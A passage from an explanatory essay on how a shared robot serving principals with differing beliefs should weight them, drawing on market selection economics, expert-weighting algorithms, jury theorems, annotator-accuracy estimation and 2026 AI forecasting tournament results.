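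One remedy is to rescale everybody's utilities so that their worst possible outcome scores 0 and their best scores 1. Multiplying your own numbers then has no effect, but the result depends on which outcomes count as possible. Suppose the robot could also drop the cake on Alice's laptop, which she values at −270 and Bob doesn't mind. Her utilities now span 300 instead of 30, so rescaling shrinks the difference between cake and no cake to a tenth of what it is for Bob. With nominally equal weights, she is treated as if her share were 1/11. She gets half of a red cake and none of a green one because of an accident the robot would never choose to cause. Nash's solution avoids this problem. Multiplying Alice's numbers by ten multiplies the product by ten for every policy, so the same policy still has the highest product.

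### How fast the better forecaster catches up

If the robot makes many decisions, later evidence may matter more than the starting weights. Suppose it rains at 70% of lunches, independently from day to day. Alice always puts the chance of rain at 70% and Bob always puts it at 60%. Each rainy lunch multiplies the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's by 70/60, or about 1.17, and each dry lunch multiplies it by 30/40, or 0.75. One dry lunch nearly cancels two rainy ones, but rainy lunches are more than twice as common, so the ratio tends to grow over time.

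The average effect is easier to calculate with the natural logarithm of the odds, because logarithms turn multiplication into addition. Each rainy lunch adds 0.154 to Alice's log-odds and each dry lunch subtracts 0.288. On average she gains 0.7 × 0.154 − 0.3 × 0.288 = 0.0216 per lunch.

This number is the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) of Bob's forecast from the truth. If the possible observations have true probabilities p(s), and a forecaster gives them probabilities q(s), the divergence is

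D = Σ p(s) × ln(p(s) / q(s)),

where the sum runs over every possible observation s. It is zero for a forecaster who gives the true probabilities and positive for anybody else. When both principals are wrong, the odds still move in favour of the one with the smaller divergence:

average change in Alice's log-odds = D(Bob) − D(Alice).

Suppose Bob starts with odds of 9 to 1 in his favour. Alice has to make up ln 9, or about 2.2, which takes about 102 lunches at 0.0216 per lunch. If Bob's starting odds were 11 times as large, at 99 to 1, she would need only about twice as many lunches, 213. The size of the disagreement matters far more, as these averages for a start of 9 to 1 show.

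| Bob's forecast (the truth and Alice's forecast are 70%) | Alice's average gain per lunch | Lunches needed to draw level |
|---|---|---|
| 69% | 0.00024 | about 9,300 |
| 65% | 0.0056 | about 390 |
| 60% | 0.0216 | about 102 |
| 50% | 0.082 | about 27 |
| 30% | 0.34 | about 7 |

When Bob's error is small, halving it roughly quadruples the wait. A principal who forecasts only slightly worse than another can therefore keep a large starting advantage for decades, although this may do little harm to the forecasts in the meantime.

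Luck also plays a large part. After 102 lunches, Alice has overtaken Bob only if at least 72 of them were rainy. The expected number is 71.4, so her chance is roughly even. It takes about 540 lunches before she is 98% likely to be ahead. For a family that eats together every day, 102 lunches take a little over three months and 540 take about a year and a half.

Alice can also prevail with a wrong forecast, as long as Bob's is worse. Suppose she says 60% and Bob says 80%, when the truth is still 70%. Both are off by ten points, but dry days count heavily against Bob because he gave them only a 20% chance. His divergence is 0.0282 and hers is 0.0216, so her share of the weight tends towards 100%, even though her forecast never improves. This looks wasteful, because the plain average of their two forecasts is exactly right. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* raises the same problem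 about market models in which the most accurate trader ends up with everything, because the traders' opposite biases can then no longer cancel out.

### When the starting point never washes out

Sometimes no amount of evidence removes the influence of the principals' starting weights or priors. In the most extreme case, a principal gives zero probability to something that then happens, as one did on the frozen lake. Her weight drops to zero and stays there, whether she started with 1% or 99%.

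Two principals can also be equally wrong. Suppose it rains at half of all lunches, Alice always says 60%, and Bob always says 40%. Each rainy lunch multiplies the odds in Alice's favor by 1.5 and each dry lunch divides them by 1.5, so on average her log-odds don't move. But after 100 lunches, the chance that the numbers of rainy and dry days differ by at least ten is more than one in three. A difference that large shifts the starting odds toward Alice or Bob by a factor of at least 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, though the lead doesn't last. *The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) shows that in a market where traders make equally large errors of this kind, each of them comes close to owning everything again and again. A robot in this situation could serve Alice almost exclusively for months and then switch to Bob, although neither is the better forecaster.

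So far both principals have kept their forecasts fixed regardless of the weather. Suppose instead that neither knows how often it rains at lunchtime, and both learn from experience by Bayesian updating. Alice starts by thinking every frequency between 0 and 100% is equally likely. Bob finds wet climates more plausible, so the density of his prior (its probability per unit of the range) is 2f at a frequency of f, while hers is 1 everywhere. After n lunches, k of them rainy, the probability Bob gave to the whole record divided by the probability Alice gave to it is exactly 2(k + 1)/(n + 2).

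If it really rains 70% of the time, this ratio settles at 1.4, which is Bob's prior density at the truth divided by Alice's. By then both of them forecast 70%, so nothing else the robot sees can change the ratio. With equal starting weights, Bob ends up with about 58% of the weight. If Alice started with odds of 9 to 1, she ends up with odds of 9 to 1.4, or about 87% of the weight. The starting weights and the difference between their priors therefore both have a permanent effect.

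Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, give a more general form of this result for learners whose priors include the truth. After t observations, a learner who has to estimate d unknown quantities has lost about (d/2) × ln t in log-odds against someone who knew the true probabilities from the start. If Alice and Bob have the same quantities to estimate, these losses cancel and only the ratio of prior densities remains. If Bob has more to estimate, Alice eventually gets all the weight.

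For example, suppose the robot's camera sorts mornings into clear, cloudy and dark. Alice correctly assumes that clear and cloudy mornings are equally common, so she has only one frequency to learn, while Bob has two. Her odds then grow roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of mornings, so it takes a hundred times as many mornings to make them ten times as large. Bob also learns the truth, and loses only because he takes longer. But if clear mornings were actually more common than cloudy ones, Alice could never learn the right frequencies, and the weight would go to Bob.

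A principal may also be proved right too late to change the decision. Suppose the robot has to decide whether to have an old oak in the garden cut down. Bob wants it gone, Alice wants to keep it, and each values getting their way at 10. If the tree surgeon is only in town today, whoever starts with more than half of the weight gets their way. If that is Bob, the tree can't be restored even if later evidence supports Alice.

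If the decision can wait, Alice and Bob will both want the robot to see the colour of the cake first. With equal starting weights, Alice is 90% sure that the colour will give her enough weight to save the tree, and Bob is 90% sure that it will give him enough to have it felled. Each expects a utility of 9 from waiting, compared with 5 from a coin toss today, so both would accept a delay that lowered their own utility by up to 4. A Pareto optimal robot therefore puts off irreversible decisions when delay loses little utility, because each principal expects the evidence to favour them. The starting weights decide the outcome when delay would lose too much.

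Finally, the robot may never do anything that tests the disagreement. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree only about whether lunch in the garden would attract wasps. Under the theorem, each person's weight depends on the probability they gave to the robot's observations, given its actions. As long as the robot lays the table indoors, Alice and Bob give those observations the same probability, so their relative weights stay the same. If Bob starts with enough weight to keep lunch indoors permanently, Alice may be right about the wasps and never gain influence for it. With more weight on Alice, the robot would have tried the garden once and found out. A Pareto optimal policy takes the value of finding out into account, but it calculates that value using the current weights.

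### How markets reward accurate forecasts

Economists have studied a similar process in markets, where wealth takes the place of weight. In the 1960s Paul Cootner argued that traders who forecast stock prices better than average would accumulate wealth, so their forecasts would increasingly influence prices. Blume and Easley, who call this idea the *market selection hypothesis*, write in their survey that economists believed it for decades before anyone checked it formally.

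In the survey's simplest example, every trader saves the same fraction of their wealth and has logarithmic utility, so each doubling of consumption is worth the same to them. Such traders do best by dividing their savings among the possible outcomes in proportion to how likely they think each one is. Suppose Alice and Bob each have 100 to bet on tomorrow's weather. Alice thinks the chance of rain is 70%, so she bets 70 on rain and 30 on dry weather. Bob thinks it is 60%, so he bets 60 and 40. They then split the pool of 200 in proportion to what each bet on the actual outcome. If it rains, Alice receives 70/130 of the pool, about 107.7, and Bob receives about 92.3. The ratio of her wealth to his rises from 1 to 7/6, the same factor by which a Pareto optimal robot would have raised her odds.

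The market also produces a combined forecast, which is the average of Alice's and Bob's forecasts weighted by wealth. Of every 200 they bet, 130 is on rain, which implies a probability of 65%. As wealth moves between them, the price of a bet on rain changes in the same way as the forecast of a Bayesian who is unsure whether to believe Alice or Bob.

The connection doesn't depend on logarithmic utility. Consider any Pareto optimal way of dividing a good between Alice and Bob over time. It maximises some weighted sum of their expected utilities, so after any history, moving a little of the good from one to the other can't increase the sum. Therefore

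λ₁ × β₁ᵗ × P₁(history) × u₁′(c₁) = λ₂ × β₂ᵗ × P₂(history) × u₂′(c₂).

The λs are the starting weights, and P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that Alice and Bob gave to what has happened so far. The *discount factor* β measures patience, and t is the number of periods that have passed. Someone with a discount factor of 0.97 cares 3% less about each period than about the one before it. The last term, u′(c), is *marginal utility*, the value of a little more consumption to someone who already consumes c.

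Apart from the discount factors, this is the same product as in the robot theorem: the person's starting weight, times the probability they gave to the observations, times what they stand to gain. When events raise the probability Alice gave to the observations relative to Bob's, her marginal utility has to fall relative to his to keep the two sides equal. People with more of something value an extra unit less, so she has to receive a larger share.

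A standard result in economics is that if people can trade freely and bet on every possible event (*complete markets*), the outcome is Pareto optimal. The equation above then applies, and what people own at the start determines their λs. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, showed that among equally patient traders, the accurate ones prosper and the market drives out the inaccurate ones. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended the result to every Pareto optimal allocation. They found that only people's beliefs and discount factors, and not their attitudes to risk, determine who survives in the long run, meaning whose consumption doesn't shrink to zero.

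Greater patience can make up for less accurate forecasts, and vice versa. The survey defines a trader's *survival index* as ln β − D, where β is the trader's discount factor and D is the KL divergence of the trader's forecasts from the truth. Any trader whose index is below the highest eventually vanishes. Suppose Alice forecasts rain perfectly but has a discount factor of 0.97, while Bob is ten percentage points off but has a discount factor of 0.995. Her index is −0.030 and his is −0.027, so Bob prevails. The same thing can happen with a shared robot. If Alice cares less and less about later decisions, she may not get her way on them even as the robot gives her preferences more weight.

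Even a tie for the highest index doesn't guarantee survival. If there are at least four possible observations, a tied trader whose beliefs lie in the middle of the other tied traders' beliefs can still vanish, because one of the others will have predicted better whatever the observations turn out to be.

These results assume that the total to be shared stays within fixed limits. If it keeps growing, the survey shows that the shape of people's utility functions matters as well, and a trader with a lower index may end up with nearly everything. Growth matters for robots too. When Bob says 60% and the truth is 70%, his odds against Alice shrink by about 2% per lunch. If what he stands to gain from the robot's decisions grows by 3% per lunch while her stakes stay the same, his side of the sum grows despite his bad forecasts.

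### When traders can't bet on everything

The result can also fail when markets are incomplete, meaning that some bets are unavailable. In an example from the survey, two people can save only by buying a single asset. The asset doubles in value every period. One of them knows this, and the other wrongly believes that it triples. The optimist saves more because of the higher expected return. Both earn the same return on what they save, so the optimist's wealth grows faster. The realist begins with half of their joint wealth and has about 2.5% of it by the tenth period.

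The realist would bet against the asset tripling, and the optimist would take the other side, but the market doesn't offer that bet. If it did, the realist would survive and the optimist would vanish. Blume and Easley admit that the example is contrived, with numbers chosen to make the calculation work. It shows that the more accurate trader need not prevail in an incomplete market, but it doesn't show how often less accurate traders prevail in real ones.

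A shared robot is in a similar position if its owners don't let it settle some of their bets. For instance, if Alice and Bob require it to always cut cakes in half, no forecast about cakes can get either of them a larger slice. Each would expect to do worse under this rule, but that may not be a good reason to reject it. In *A Case for Incomplete Markets*, Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2015) propose a way to rank financial systems when people's beliefs differ, and use it to argue that restrictions such as borrowing limits and transaction costs can sometimes make people better off.

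### How new the 2017 result was

Both 2017 papers on shared machines survey earlier work on social choice, bargaining, multi-agent systems and decisions with several objectives, and conclude that neither this work nor related work deals with objectives that come from people with different beliefs. That is plausible for the machine learning research they list, which is mostly about trading off several objectives under a single set of probabilities. But other related work had already addressed the problem about fifty years earlier.

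Wilson (1967), in *A Pareto-Optimal Dividend Policy*, derived a Pareto optimal policy over time for a *syndicate*, a group of people who make risky decisions together and share the proceeds. He solved only a mathematically tractable special case, in which the group acts like a single person whose attitude to risk and probabilities combine those of the members, and he gave explicit formulas for both. He developed the idea further in *The theory of syndicates* (1968). Its main result required linear contracts, under which a member's share rises in a straight line with the payoff, for syndicates whose members hold different beliefs. *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules* (Amershi and Stoeckenius, 1983) corrected this result by proving that such contracts are sufficient but not necessary.

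Economists had also studied how these arrangements develop step by step. Ten years before the papers on shared machines, Beker and Espino (2007) gave a complete recursive description of Pareto optimal allocations among Bayesians with different priors, in which each period's allocation is worked out from the previous period's state. So Critch's guess that researchers had rarely combined decisions over time with disagreement does not hold for economics. Neither paper's survey of related work includes these economists.

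It was already well established in economics that Pareto optimality moves resources towards whoever predicted better, but Critch and Russell extended this result to machines. In the economists' models, traders don't affect the weather or the stock market, and the only decision is how to divide a good that comes in any quantity. A robot changes the world by acting, sees it through unreliable sensors, and often faces choices that it can't divide, such as whether to fell a tree. The economists also assume that each extra unit of the good is worth less than the one before and that a person's utility is a sum over separate periods. Critch and Russell need neither assumption, because their robot can randomise between plans and their utility functions apply to whole histories.

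Both literatures also largely leave out how people learn from each other. Critch and Russell assume that the principals have already learned everything they can from each other's opinions. Blume and Easley write in their survey that there is little to report about markets where some people have better information than others. The best result they could find, by George Mailath and Sandroni, is an elaborate example in which better-informed traders drive out less-informed ones under some conditions.

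## Learning who is accurate from a record of forecasts

So far the robot has had a complete model of what Alice and Bob believe, including how each would interpret a dark sky or a faulty camera. Real people may be unable to supply one, as a reviewer of the frozen lake experiment pointed out. A record of forecasts requires much less from them. Each evening Alice and Bob tell the robot their chance of rain at lunch, and the next day the robot compares their forecasts with the weather. It doesn't need to know how they arrived at their numbers, or what they would have said about questions they were never asked.

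### Scoring one forecast

A *scoring rule* turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. The two rules here measure *loss*, so lower is better. The *logarithmic score*, or log loss, is −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The *Brier score*, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is the squared difference between the forecast probability of rain and the outcome, which is 1 if it rained and 0 if it stayed dry. Here are both scores for the forecasts that Alice and Bob made on Friday.

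| Forecast | Log loss if it rains | Log loss if it stays dry | Brier score if it rains | Brier score if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, 20% chance of rain | 1.61 | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Bob, 60% chance of rain | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.16 | 0.36 |

Both rules are *proper*, which means that forecasters who want the lowest expected loss should report what they believe. Some sensible-looking rules are not proper, such as scoring by the plain distance between forecast and outcome. Under that rule, Alice, who believes 20%, would expect a loss of 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 for reporting 20%, but only 0.2 for reporting 0%. Under the Brier score, someone who believes b and reports f adds (f − b)² to their expected loss, so honesty is best. Under log loss, the addition is the KL divergence, the same quantity that determined how fast Bob's weight fell. Neither rule ensures honesty from people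 who care more about steering the robot than about their score.

The rules differ most in how heavily they penalize near-certain forecasts that turn out wrong. If Alice gives rain a 1% chance and it rains, her log loss is 4.6. If she said 0.01%, her loss is 9.2, and if she said zero, it is infinite. The Brier score never exceeds 1, so it penalizes typing errors less, as well as people who say "no chance" when they mean "probably not".

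### Turning scores into weights

The standard way to learn from these scores is an algorithm called *multiplicative weights*, also known as Hedge or the exponentially weighted average forecaster. *MetaCURL* (2024), a paper on machine learning in changing environments, sets it out in roughly these steps:

1. Give every person a starting weight, so that the weights add up to one.
2. Before each event, collect everybody's forecasts and predict with their weighted average.
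3. After the event, calculate each person's loss.
4. Multiply each person's weight by exp(−rate × loss), rescale the weights so that they add up to one again, and go back to step 2.

The rate controls how strongly the robot reacts to a single result. Suppose Alice gives rain a 20% chance and Bob gives it 60%. They start with equal weights, so the robot predicts 40%, and it rains. With the Brier score and a rate of 1/2, the robot multiplies Alice's weight by exp(−0.32), or 0.73, and Bob's by exp(−0.08), or 0.92. After rescaling, she has 44% and he has 56%. With log loss and a rate of 1, the multiplier is the probability each person gave to rain, so Alice drops to 25% and Bob rises to 75%. The log loss update is Bayesian updating, the same multiplication that shifted the weights in Critch and Russell's theorem.

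The algorithm's main attraction is that it limits *regret*, which is how much more loss the robot accumulates than a given person does. Under log loss, the robot's regret against any person is at most ln(1/w), where w is that person's starting weight. With ten people and equal starting weights, the robot's total loss exceeds the best person's by at most ln 10, or about 2.3, no matter how long it runs. The proof uses the product of the probabilities that the robot gave to each day's actual weather. Because of the way the weights update, this product equals the sum of each person's corresponding product multiplied by their starting weight. Every term in that sum is positive, so the robot's product is at least w times any given person's product. Taking −ln of both sides gives the bound.

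*Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017) gives the more general bound, (1/rate) × ln(1/w), which holds for any loss function that curves enough for the chosen rate. The Brier score allows a rate of up to 1/2, so the robot trails the best of ten people by at most 4.6 Brier points.

Other kinds of loss give weaker guarantees. *MetaCURL* also states a bound for any loss that stays between 0 and 1 and is convex, meaning that the loss of an averaged forecast is never larger than the average of the separate losses. With N people, T rounds, equal starting weights and a well-chosen rate, the regret is at most

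√(T × ln(N) / 2).

For 1,000 rounds and ten people, the bound is about 34, or 0.034 per round, with a learning rate of about 0.14. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) proves a bound twice as large, about 68, for a machine that follows one randomly chosen person each round instead of averaging, and refers readers to a tighter analysis. *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates the theorem for losses between 0 and L. With the learning rate adjusted for that range, the bound is L times as large. Log loss has no upper limit, so it needs a separate proof.

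None of these guarantees assume anything about the weather, so they hold even if somebody chooses it each day to make the robot's forecasts as bad as possible. But they only compare the robot with the people it listens to, so if all ten forecast badly, the robot will too.

The betting market in which Alice and Bob staked 100 each does the same job without a central scorekeeper. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer and Langford, 2012) showed that the price in such a market has low log regret against the best trader if every trader follows the Kelly rule, which maximises the long-run growth of a trader's wealth.

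These weights apply only to forecasts. Step 3 compares a prediction with what happened, and no outcome at lunch could show that Bob is wrong to dislike wasps. If Alice has earned 95% of the weight on rain after a year, the robot can rely on her for the weather and still count her enjoyment and Bob's equally. In Critch and Russell's theorem, a single number must set the weight of both a person's forecasts and their values. The algorithm doesn't require this, and its guarantees would not cover using its weights for values.

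### Weighing yes-or-no judgments

Sometimes people give only a verdict, such as "the mushroom is safe to eat". In his *jury theorem* of 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if voters are independent and each is right more than half the time, the probability that the majority is right approaches 100% as more voters join. If each is right 60% of the time, the majority of three voters is right 64.8% of the time, and the majority of 101 about 98% of the time. If each is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority less accurate. With 101 voters who are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right only about 2% of the time.

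Voters who differ in accuracy should not have equal votes. *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1982) showed that the best weight for a voter who is right with probability p is log(p / (1 − p)), assuming that voters err independently, both answers are equally likely in advance and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. The formula follows from Bayesian updating, since a "yes" from someone who is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds of yes by 9 and so adds log 9 to the log-odds. Someone who is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and someone who is right 40% of the time gets a negative weight, because the AI should lean towards the opposite of whatever they say.

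Suppose Alice is right about mushrooms 90% of the time, while Bob and their neighbour Carol are each right 60% of the time. A simple majority of the three is right 79.2% of the time. Alice's optimal weight is ln 9, or about 2.2, and Bob's and Carol's are about 0.4 each. Those two cannot outvote her, so the best rule is to do what Alice says. It would take six people as accurate as Bob, all disagreeing with her, to justify overruling her.

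This advantage shrinks quickly when the experts are closer in accuracy. If Alice is right only 70% of the time, the optimal rule still follows her alone, but a simple majority is right 69.6% of the time. The robot would gain 0.4 percentage points by knowing who the best judge is, but if it picked the wrong person, its accuracy would fall to 60%. Following the person it thinks is best therefore beats a majority vote only if the robot is more than 96% sure it has picked correctly.

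Reaching that level of confidence takes a lot of questions. If two people each answer n independent questions, and one is right 70% of the time on average and the other 60%, the difference between their records has a standard error of √((0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4) / n). The true gap of ten points equals two standard errors when n is 180, and even then the observed gap has only about an even chance of being that large. By the same standard, telling 90% from 60% takes about 15 questions each, and telling 62% from 60% takes nearly 5,000. A household may never ask that many questions about mushrooms. Probabilities usually give more information per question than verdicts alone, which is a good reason to ask for them.

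### Shared mistakes, changing skill and unfamiliar questions

Condorcet's theorem and the optimal weights both assume that people make their mistakes independently. But Bob and Carol may read the same mushroom guide and repeat its mistakes. If forecasters' errors are equally large and each pair has a correlation of 0.3, averaging their forecasts cannot reduce the variance of the error below 30% of one person's, however many forecasters there are. The average is therefore always less accurate than that of four equally good forecasters whose errors are independent. When frontier language models predicted the results of football matches in 2026, they agreed with each other far more often than they were right, so a majority vote among them did not improve accuracy.

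The regret guarantees hold even when forecasters' errors are correlated, because their proofs don't require independent errors. But duplicate forecasts distort the starting weights. If five people copy Bob's forecasts and everyone starts with equal weight, Bob's view starts with six times the weight of Alice's.

Skill can also change. Suppose Alice forecasts rain at the true 70% for 1,000 lunches while Bob says 60%, and then they swap forecasts. Her log-odds have grown by 21.6 on average, so Bob needs roughly another 1,000 lunches to undo that. A simple remedy is to keep everybody's share at 1% or more, which reduces the number to about 213. *Efficient Tracking of Large Classes of Experts* (2011) bounds the robot's regret against a rival who can switch forecasters up to C times. With a suitable rate, regret over n rounds grows in proportion to √((C + 1) × n), apart from a logarithmic factor,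 so allowing three switches doubles the bound compared with allowing none. Markets can adapt in a similar way. Beygelzimer and Langford found that when traders stake only a fraction of what the Kelly rule recommends, the price settles on a frequency that counts recent events more than old ones.

A person's accuracy in one field may be a poor guide to their accuracy in another, and a robot that gives each person a single weight cannot account for this. It could keep separate records for the weather, mushrooms and train times, but each record would then be shorter, and the robot would take longer to collect the 180 questions for each.

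To compare possible actions, a shared robot needs *conditional* forecasts, which answer questions such as "if we cut down the oak, will the cellar flood?" But it only learns the outcome of the action it takes. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes a test by the Forecasting Research Institute in which AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The test was about a year old in late 2026, and the institute was preparing a new one. Experts there expected AI systems to improve gradually on conditional questions and thought they were still behind the best human forecasters.

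### What tournaments show about skill and weighting

The best-known evidence on lasting skill comes from *superforecasters*, the top performers in a series of tournaments sponsored by US intelligence agencies. In 2015, Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Mellers and colleagues also reported that superforecasters stayed highly accurate two years running, although one would expect people picked for high scores to slip back once their luck ran out. They may have stayed accurate partly because the organisers put them in elite teams. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, cites randomised trials from the same research project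 in which teams consistently beat individuals.

AI forecasters' rankings have been less steady. The forecasting startup Preseen came third in the Spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, an online tournament, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose author works with the company. The Hindustan Times reported that Preseen missed the top five in the summer cup. Developers keep changing their bots, so a bot's record from last season may come from a version no longer in use.

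The closest thing to a test of weighting is Metaculus's series of tournaments between AI bots and a team of ten professional forecasters. Ben Wilson analysed the spring round in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026). Metaculus ranked the bots on questions the professionals had not answered, took the median of the top bots' forecasts, and compared it with the professionals' merged forecast on other questions. The best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, where zero means equally good. Teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, with no clear differences between sizes. Performance began to dip beyond ten bots, and teams of 30 or more were clearly worse.

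The contrast was even larger in the summer round, where the top ten bots scored −0.26 and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 (*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson, 2026). So past scores were very useful for leaving out weak forecasters. Neither round tested whether weighting the top ten unequally would have helped, but the spring results suggest there may be little to gain. When forecasters have similar skills and short records, equal weights are hard to beat, as they were with the mushrooms.

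### How AI forecasters now compare with people

In September 2026, an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AIs took second and fifth place, and people came third and fourth. The winning bot, laertes, finished just ahead of the startup Mantic, according to CNA's *AI startup Mantic raises $25 million for superhuman forecasting* (2026). Hindustan Times reported that Jeffrey Liang, who built laertes, estimated he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

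Mantic's chief executive told CNA that his system had avoided a herd mentality. Human forecasters overwhelmingly bet that Shakira's "Dai Dai" would not overtake "Waka Waka" on the Billboard Hot 100, but "Dai Dai" did. A single question is weak evidence of accuracy, and even a whole cup is weaker evidence than it seems. As Hindustan Times noted, the human entrants are not necessarily the best in the world, and a four-month contest doesn't test forecasts that reach years ahead. Telling the Future compares these wins to exhibition results rather than stringent head-to-head contests.

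Metaculus's more careful comparisons still put its professionals very slightly ahead of the bots. The bot team's score against them was −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in the summer results, which Wilson published on 1 December 2026. The summer gap is far too small to show that either side was better (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot in summer, down from nine in spring. Metaculus (2026) projected in February that AI systems could pass its professionals by mid-2027.

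These scores also show how readily a Bayesian robot shifts weight in response to weak evidence. On yes-or-no questions, a Metaculus head-to-head score is 100 times the difference between the two sides' log scores. If we treat all 99 spring questions as yes-or-no questions, the average score of −1.25 shifts the log-odds by a total of about 1.24. A robot that began with equal weights would have ended up trusting the professionals over the bots by 3.4 to 1. Yet the 95% confidence interval for the average ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the bots may have been the better forecasters.

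The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. One system, from Cassi AI, was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction platforms. But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and uses statistical extrapolation to compare them with newer systems. It planned to collect new predictions in autumn 2026.

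Good Judgment objects to the frozen baseline, and adds that the superforecasters worked mostly alone and had little chance to update their forecasts. It has a commercial interest in the answer, but the objection is fair. Early leads can also disappear. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reports that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecaster median on the benchmark's preliminary leaderboard in March 2026, but only one did by April. Further results from the institute have favoured AI since then, including 17 submissions that ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard in July.

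The most important objection for combining forecasts is that a forecaster may just be copying. Good Judgment notes that forecasts from an older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown. Such a model can score very well and still add almost nothing for a robot that already sees those prices. A score measures how accurate a forecaster is alone, but how much the forecaster adds to a group also depends on what the others already know.

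### Estimating accuracy without knowing the answers

Often nobody learns the right answer. For example, companies that train AI systems pay many people to label images or comments, and usually have no answer key for most of them. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's accuracy without an answer key. Their method starts with a guess at the true labels, such as the majority's choice. It then estimates how often each person makes each kind of mistake, uses those error rates to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much. Crowdsourcing researchers and machine learning developers still use models of this kind to merge labels and find careless annotators.

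An example with three people shows why this can work. Alice is right 90% of the time, Bob and Carol are each right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Alice agrees with each of the others 58% of the time, and Bob and Carol agree with each other 52% of the time. Doubling each agreement rate and subtracting one gives 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. To find Alice's accuracy, the robot multiplies the two numbers for Alice's pairs, divides by the third and takes the square root, which gives 0.8. Adding one and halving gives 90%. The robot can do this without learning any of the right answers, but it has to assume that people are right more often than not.

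Now suppose Bob and Carol use the same faulty mushroom guide. Each is still right 60% of the time, but they agree with each other 80% of the time. The same calculation now estimates Alice's accuracy at about 60% and the other two's at about 89%. The robot would then follow Bob and Carol whenever they agree and be right 68% of the time overall, although Alice is right 90% of the time. Developers can guard against this by including some questions with known answers, or by modelling which annotators share sources.

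A more basic problem is that the model assumes every question has a right answer. If ten people label a photo as a cat or a dog and disagree, somebody probably made a mistake. But if the robot asks them whether lunch in the garden is pleasant, seven may say yes and three may say no because they hate wasps. The model would treat the three as inaccurate. If they disagreed with the other seven about every meal, it would put their accuracy at zero and count each "no" from them as evidence for "yes". More data would make the robot more confident in this mistake, because the three would keep answering honestly about what they like.

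## Whether accurate prediction should earn more say over values

The three people who hate wasps lost their influence because a model mistook their tastes for errors. Under Critch and Russell's theorem, Bob loses weight only when he predicts badly, but he then loses it on every question, including where he likes to eat. The argument for treating him this way is short:

1. Alice and Bob each judge a deal by their own beliefs.
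2. If both of them prefer one deal to another in advance, the robot should carry out the one they prefer.
3. So the robot has to give more weight to whoever predicts better.

The proof shows that the conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who can't accept the conclusion has to reject a premise or a background assumption, such as the assumption that Alice and Bob will stick to the deal.

### Why forecasts differ from tastes

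Alice presumably has to judge a deal by her own beliefs, because if she trusted Bob's forecast of the cake's colour more than her own, she would already have adopted it. But a designer deciding what is good for both of them can see that their forecasts contradict each other.

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, compare two trades. In one, Alice and Bob each have an apple and a banana. Alice likes apples twice as much as bananas and Bob likes bananas twice as much as apples, so they swap until she has both apples and he has both bananas. In the other, Ann and Bill have a dollar each. Ann thinks there is a two-thirds chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, and Bill thinks the chance is one third. They agree that Ann will get both dollars if it does and Bill will get both if it doesn't, so each expects about $1.33 instead of $1. The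 same equations describe both trades, with "a dollar if oil is expensive" in place of an apple. But nobody has a reason to talk Alice out of liking apples, whereas Ann and Bill can't both be right about oil. If they agreed on a probability, whatever it was, they couldn't both expect to gain from the bet.

One can resist this by appealing to the theory of the statistician Leonard Savage, which derives a person's probabilities and utilities from their choices between gambles. If neither means anything apart from those choices, Alice's forecast is no more open to criticism than her love of apples. Gilboa and colleagues accept that this view is coherent, but point out that people ask experts for probabilities and criticise bets for unreasonable odds, and rarely treat tastes the same way. Critch made a similar distinction when he told Filan that we should leave people's preferences as they are,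 or try not to disturb them, but that people can share information and update each other's beliefs.

### Agreement for contradictory reasons

If a robot carries out whatever everybody prefers, it will sometimes help people do something foolish. In an example that the economists Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler published in 2004, two men both want to fight a duel because each expects to win. Suppose winning is worth 10 to each of them, losing is worth −50, and calling off the duel is worth 0. If each man is 90% sure he will win, each expects 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 from the duel, so both prefer to fight. But fighting is worthwhile only for a man whose chance of winning is above five in six, which can be true of at most one of them, so their friends can tell that at least one of them is making a mistake without knowing who is the better shot.

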